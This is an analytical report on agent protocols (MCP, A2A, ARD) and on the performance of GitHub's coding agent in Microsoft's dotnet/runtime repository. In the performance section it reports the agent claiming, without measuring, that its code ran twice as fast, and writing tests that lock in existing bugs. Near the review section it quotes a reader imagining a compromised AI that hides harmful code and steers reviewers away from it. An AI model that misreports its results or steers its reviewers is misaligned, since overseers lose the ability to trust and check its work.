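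Downloads exaggerate the number of people involved, because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly. Tool calls are better evidence of use. By August 2026, ChatGPT users were generating 98 times as many MCP calls as in January, and the number more than doubled in August alone, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). The foundation gives no absolute number for ChatGPT, and a single request can produce several calls. To help someone prepare for a meeting, for example, ChatGPT may check a calendar, search Slack and email, and open a document. Even so, an increase of that size leaves little doubt that MCP has become the usual way to connect models to tools.

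A2A is harder to judge. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) announced that more than 150 organisations supported it and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had built it into their cloud platforms. Some companies were using it in live systems in fields such as supply chains and finance. But supporting a standard takes a company little effort, and these figures don't measure how many tasks agents hand to one another.

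NLWeb seems to have no public usage figures, and without them Scott's comparison with HTML looks premature. At Build 2026, Microsoft introduced another system for the agentic web, Web IQ, which supplies AI models with information to base their answers on.

### Finding agents and tools

MCP and A2A work once an agent knows where to connect. In 2026 Microsoft, Google and others drafted a specification for how agents find this out, called Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD). Junjie Bu of Google, Shaun Smith of the AI company Hugging Face, and R.V. Guha of Microsoft, who also created NLWeb, wrote the draft. API Evangelist dates it to 28 May, and Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec* reports that the contributors released it on 17 June.

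Under ARD, a courier company would put a description of its agents and tools at a standard address on its own website. Anyone could collect such descriptions into a searchable index. The shop's refund agent could then search an index for help with a missing parcel, find the courier's agent and contact it through A2A. ARD is not used in the conversation that follows. GitHub and Hugging Face have built search features that use ARD.

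ARD is for finding agents, and it "doesn't replace authentication, authorization, governance, or organizational trust decisions", Microsoft engineer Jennifer Marsman told InfoQ (2026). Microsoft has published separate specifications for some of these, including Agent Hooks, a common way to apply rules to agents built with different software. Microsoft complained that most existing controls only observe what an agent does and let it continue if the control itself crashes.

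Eleven companies contributed to ARD, or ten if GitHub counts as part of Microsoft. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them, which matters because their assistants would be some of the most important users of any index. Marsman expects many competing indexes, each ranking results in its own way. If a few of them become popular, their owners will influence which agents get work, much as search engines influence which websites get readers. That would restore the power of aggregators, which Nadella expected the agentic web to weaken.

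## How the coding agent performed after Build, and what Parikh said next

GitHub's staff had used the coding agent for nearly three months before Build. On launch day, the agent's product lead wrote in an online discussion that about 400 employees had tried it in more than 300 repositories and had merged almost 1,000 of its pull requests. The agent was already the fifth-largest contributor to the repository where GitHub was building it.

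So GitHub was using its own product, but these numbers don't give a success rate, because the product lead didn't count the pull requests that staff rejected. A thousand merges would be impressive from 1,200 attempts, but from 5,000 it would mean that reviewers rejected most of the work. Microsoft's .NET team, which works in public, later published the number of attempts as well as merges.

### A bad first month in .NET

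.NET is Microsoft's platform for building and running software. Its central repository, dotnet/runtime, has about 14 million lines of code, and the team started using the coding agent there on the day it launched.

One early task involved regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text. One pattern made .NET crash because the code read past the end of the text, so the agent added a check to prevent that. Stephen Toub, a .NET developer, urged the agent to find out why the code read past the end in the first place, but it kept its check and wrote tests for it. According to LeadDev's *Is GitHub's coding agent your newest junior dev?* (2025), the team closed the pull request after the agent could not access the software it needed to build and test its work.

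Another pull request drew more than a hundred comments, many of them hostile, before the team locked the discussion. Critics on Reddit and Hacker News compared the agent to an incompetent contractor, and some said Microsoft was forcing it on the .NET team. Toub denied there was any mandate. Microsoft didn't answer when LeadDev asked whether it set targets for using the agent.

The agent did better at documentation. When given a description of a change that could break other people's programs, it found the three relevant pages and updated them. Reviewers corrected some grammar and a wrong date. David Colwell of the testing company Tricentis told LeadDev that the job suited an agent because it was small and the mistakes were easy to spot. He was much less willing to let an agent work alone on ordinary code, and compared such an agent to a junior developer who never learns.

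Toub later blamed the team's lack of preparation. GitHub's default limits on internet access had blocked the packages that .NET needs, and nobody had written the instruction file that explains how to build the project, so the agent could neither compile nor test its code. That explains a lot of the trouble, but probably not why the agent treated the symptom of the regular expression bug rather than its cause.

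### Ten months in dotnet/runtime

Microsoft published Toub's study of the agent's work in dotnet/runtime from 19 May 2025 to 22 March 2026. Developers with maintainer rights had the agent open 878 pull requests. The team merged 535 and closed 253 without merging them, and 90 were still open.

Toub gives a success rate of 67.9%. He leaves out the open pull requests and divides 535 by the 788 that the team had decided on (535 + 253). Dividing by all 878 gives 61%, but that counts every open pull request as a failure. His method is fairer, although it may slightly overstate the agent's success rate if the difficult pull requests stay open longest.

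By the same measure, Microsoft's human developers succeeded 87.1% of the time and outside contributors 79.7%. People kept more of the difficult work for themselves, which favours the agent in this comparison. But they also gave it experiments they might never have opened a pull request for themselves, which puts it at a disadvantage.

The agent's success rate rose from 41.7% in May 2025 to about 71% in the first three months of 2026. Toub gives most of the credit to preparation, which he concludes "matters more than the model". The team gave the agent access to the packages it needed and wrote down the exact build commands, then kept adding rules about testing and style. The success rate was 38.1% for pull requests from before the first of these changes and 69% for later ones.

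Preparation clearly helped, since an agent that can't compile its code is bound to struggle, and the rate had already reached 69.2% in June. But the "before" figure rests on at most 24 pull requests, because the agent opened only that many in May. The "after" figure covers months in which, as Toub acknowledges, the models improved and developers learned which jobs to assign. The comparison can't separate these causes, so it doesn't show that preparation mattered more than the model.

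Results also varied by type of task:

| Type of task | Pull requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and cleanup | 77 | 84.7% |
| Testing | 99 | 75.6% |
| Refactoring | 86 | 69.7% |
| Bug fixes | 317 | 69.4% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Updates and upgrades | 44 | 67.4% |
| New features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Performance | 46 | 54.5% |
| Other | 26 | 11.5% |

The agent did best when a developer could say exactly what to change. In one cleanup job it removed obsolete settings from 112 files, though it missed many until Toub told it to search the whole repository. On performance work, it could write complicated optimisations on request but was poor at judging whether they helped. It would claim, without measuring, that code now ran twice as fast. The team requires measurements for every performance change, and has since taught the agent to request them from an existing benchmarking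 bot.

The agent also tended to stop early. Toub once asked for tests that would exercise as close to 100% of a cryptography library as possible. The first attempt reached 71.8%. Four more requests, including one to keep going until 90%, raised coverage to 75.1%.

Toub suggests that new projects are easier for the agent than old ones. He contrasts dotnet/runtime with a C# toolkit for using MCP, begun in 2025, where the agent's success rate was 77.3%. His figures for other repositories don't fit this well. Aspire, begun in 2023, had the lowest rate of the seven he compared, at 64.8%, while the decades-old C# compiler reached 74.7%. The MCP toolkit follows a written specification, which leaves the agent less to guess, and this may explain its success rate better than its age does.

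### What a merge does and doesn't prove

In 280 of the 535 merged pull requests, a person added code to the agent's branch. The other 255 were about a third of the 788 that the team decided on, which suggests that the agent could write the whole change in dotnet/runtime closer to one time in three than two in three. Even then, reviewers often asked it for revisions. Microsoft counted 158 pull requests that were merged with no changes to the agent's first attempt.

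Merged code can also be wrong. Toub looked for merged changes that the team later reversed and found 3 among the agent's 535 and 33 among the other 4,251. This is mildly reassuring, but developers can only reverse mistakes they have noticed. The agent opened 518 of its 878 pull requests in 2026, so developers had had less than three months to notice many of its mistakes.

Tests are a particular worry because they made up about two-thirds of the lines the agent added. The agent sometimes wrote tests that treated an existing bug as correct behaviour. When someone later fixes such a bug, the test fails, which makes the fix look wrong.

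Microsoft was also studying its own product. Toub and one colleague, Jan Kotas, requested about 28% of the agent's pull requests. Toub reports the failures openly but explains them generously. He had an AI model sort the 253 closed pull requests by cause, and it attributed only 41 to a wrong approach. Another 112 were mostly drafts that expired after 30 days without activity. Toub calls these failures of backlog management, since the agent had delivered something and nobody reviewed it. But some developers may have glanced at a poor draft and let it expire, which would leave much the same record.

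### Review becomes the bottleneck

On a Saturday in October 2025, Toub assigned more than 20 old issues to the agent from his phone during a children's birthday party. By evening he had reviewed 22 pull requests. One made a single-line change to fix a subtle bug in code he didn't know well. He thought finding it himself could have taken a day. The team abandoned another after more than 20 commits because it needed judgment about how to organise the code.

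He did something similar on a flight in January 2026 and opened nine pull requests, seven of which the team eventually merged. He estimated that each needed 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, which meant five to nine hours of work, much of it for his colleagues. A week later three were still open, although he had been following up with people.

The agent's merged pull requests also took more discussion, with a median of 10 comments compared with 7 for those written by people. Toub and Kotas wrote 36% of the human feedback on the agent's work, and Toub worried about what would happen if key reviewers burned out. But the number of people commenting rose from 12 in the first month to 80 in February 2026.

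Toub proposes using more AI in reviewing. Copilot already comments on every pull request in the repository, and he would like it to point out which parts need close attention and which are uninteresting. One reader asked what would happen if a compromised AI hid something harmful and then steered reviewers away from it. The reply was that anyone can submit code to .NET, and the team reviews the agent's work no differently. That describes the existing process fairly, but Toub's proposal would change it by letting AI influence where reviewers look.

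### Parikh's claims that autumn

Parikh gave a more positive account of backlogs at Microsoft's Ignite conference in November 2025. He told Runtime, whose travel Microsoft had paid for, that a Singapore Airlines team had used GitHub Copilot to update part of the airline's customer app in five weeks instead of the planned 11. Within about two months, he said, the team had also completed every feature and bug fix on its list, and he asked, "Who talks about having zero backlog?"

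This account of one customer's success comes from the supplier, and Parikh credited Copilot in general, so the coding agent's share is unclear. He also told Analyse Asia that saving so much time was "not very common". The .NET record supports part of his claim. A fifth of the agent's pull requests that were linked to an issue dealt with problems more than two years old, which the team would probably have left alone for months or years more. But dotnet/runtime still had a backlog, and some of the work that had been waiting as open issues was now waiting for review.

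Parikh's description of how programmers' work is changing holds up better. He told Analyse Asia that people used to spend a lot of time writing code and a little on specification and testing. Now their time was shifting to specification and testing, while agents worked on several projects in parallel. He went further with Runtime, describing advanced engineers who give a complex job to a team of agents and use other agents to help check the result. He thought developers who used AI only to complete lines of code were "at risk of being left behind".

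Toub's own work changed in much this way. From October 2025 to March 2026, the agent wrote 77% of the pull requests he contributed to dotnet/runtime, and he spent his time choosing tasks and reviewing the results. Parikh told both interviewers that a person still has to watch what the agents produce. But he presented verification as work people would have time for, whereas the people working on .NET didn't have enough time for it.

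Parikh told Analyse Asia that "literally anybody" could start writing software with a prompt, and that all it took was persistence, curiosity and iteration. Bernard Leong, the host, had noticed that beginners got perhaps 70% of the way and then became frustrated, so he advised them to take a programming class at that point.

The .NET study can't settle this, because everyone who used the agent there was already trusted to maintain the code. Occasional users had a success rate of 66.1%, compared with 69.2% for heavy users, so experience with the agent itself mattered little. Knowing the software seems to have mattered much more. Toub found it hard to judge the agent's answer when he didn't already have a good idea of the solution. Parikh may well be right about a small personal app, where mistakes do little harm, but a beginner would have had no way to tell that the agent's regular expression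 fix was bad.

### GitHub joins CoreAI

During 2025 Microsoft moved all of GitHub into CoreAI, which was already responsible for Copilot. Runtime noted that the Universe conference in October was GitHub's first since the move. By then Parikh led roughly 10,000 people, according to Sources' *Microsoft's agent platform play*, a newsletter article based partly on an interview with him. He wanted GitHub to be where developers found the tools and community for the new way of working, in which they would "delegate the actual calories they spend to GPUs".

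At that conference GitHub introduced Agent HQ, which lets coding agents from other companies, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, work inside GitHub. Sources saw a defensive motive, since tools such as Cursor were already managing whole programming jobs, and developers who came to prefer them might eventually move their code off GitHub. Agent HQ gives GitHub a role even when customers choose a rival's agent, which is the same idea as the agent factory, applied to programming.

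Parikh was still executive vice president of CoreAI in late 2026. The biography on Parikh's Universe post that October lists GitHub among his teams.

### Coding agents in late 2026

GitHub has since removed some of the limits the coding agent had at launch, when it could work in only one repository at a time. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 GitHub showed a Copilot app that runs agents across several repositories in parallel. Developers can start a session in the app and continue it in VS Code, on the web or from the command line. They can also schedule jobs for what GitHub now calls Copilot cloud agent. Copilot's automations can learn from their results and propose changes to themselves, but a developer has to approve the changes.

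At the same event, Microsoft introduced Copilot Fusion, which chooses one model or a mix for each step of a coding task. Parikh wrote that its top version came within two points of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 Max on an index of coding agents run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, at half the cost and in 40% less time per task. Fusion makes a better case for offering many models than a long menu does, because customers no longer have to work out which model suits each job. According to Constantin, Nadella added that the system running Copilot's agents was now in Foundry, so customers can build on the same system Microsoft uses.

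Toub's data ends in March 2026, and many of the pull requests in it came from models that are now several generations old. The weaknesses he found, particularly in performance work, may be smaller now.

More than 40% of the pull requests that developers opened on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). That was 110 million pull requests, about six times as many as in March. These figures count drafts and don't measure their quality. They imply that the total number of pull requests, from people and agents together, at least doubled in six months. .NET's reviewers were struggling to keep up even before then.
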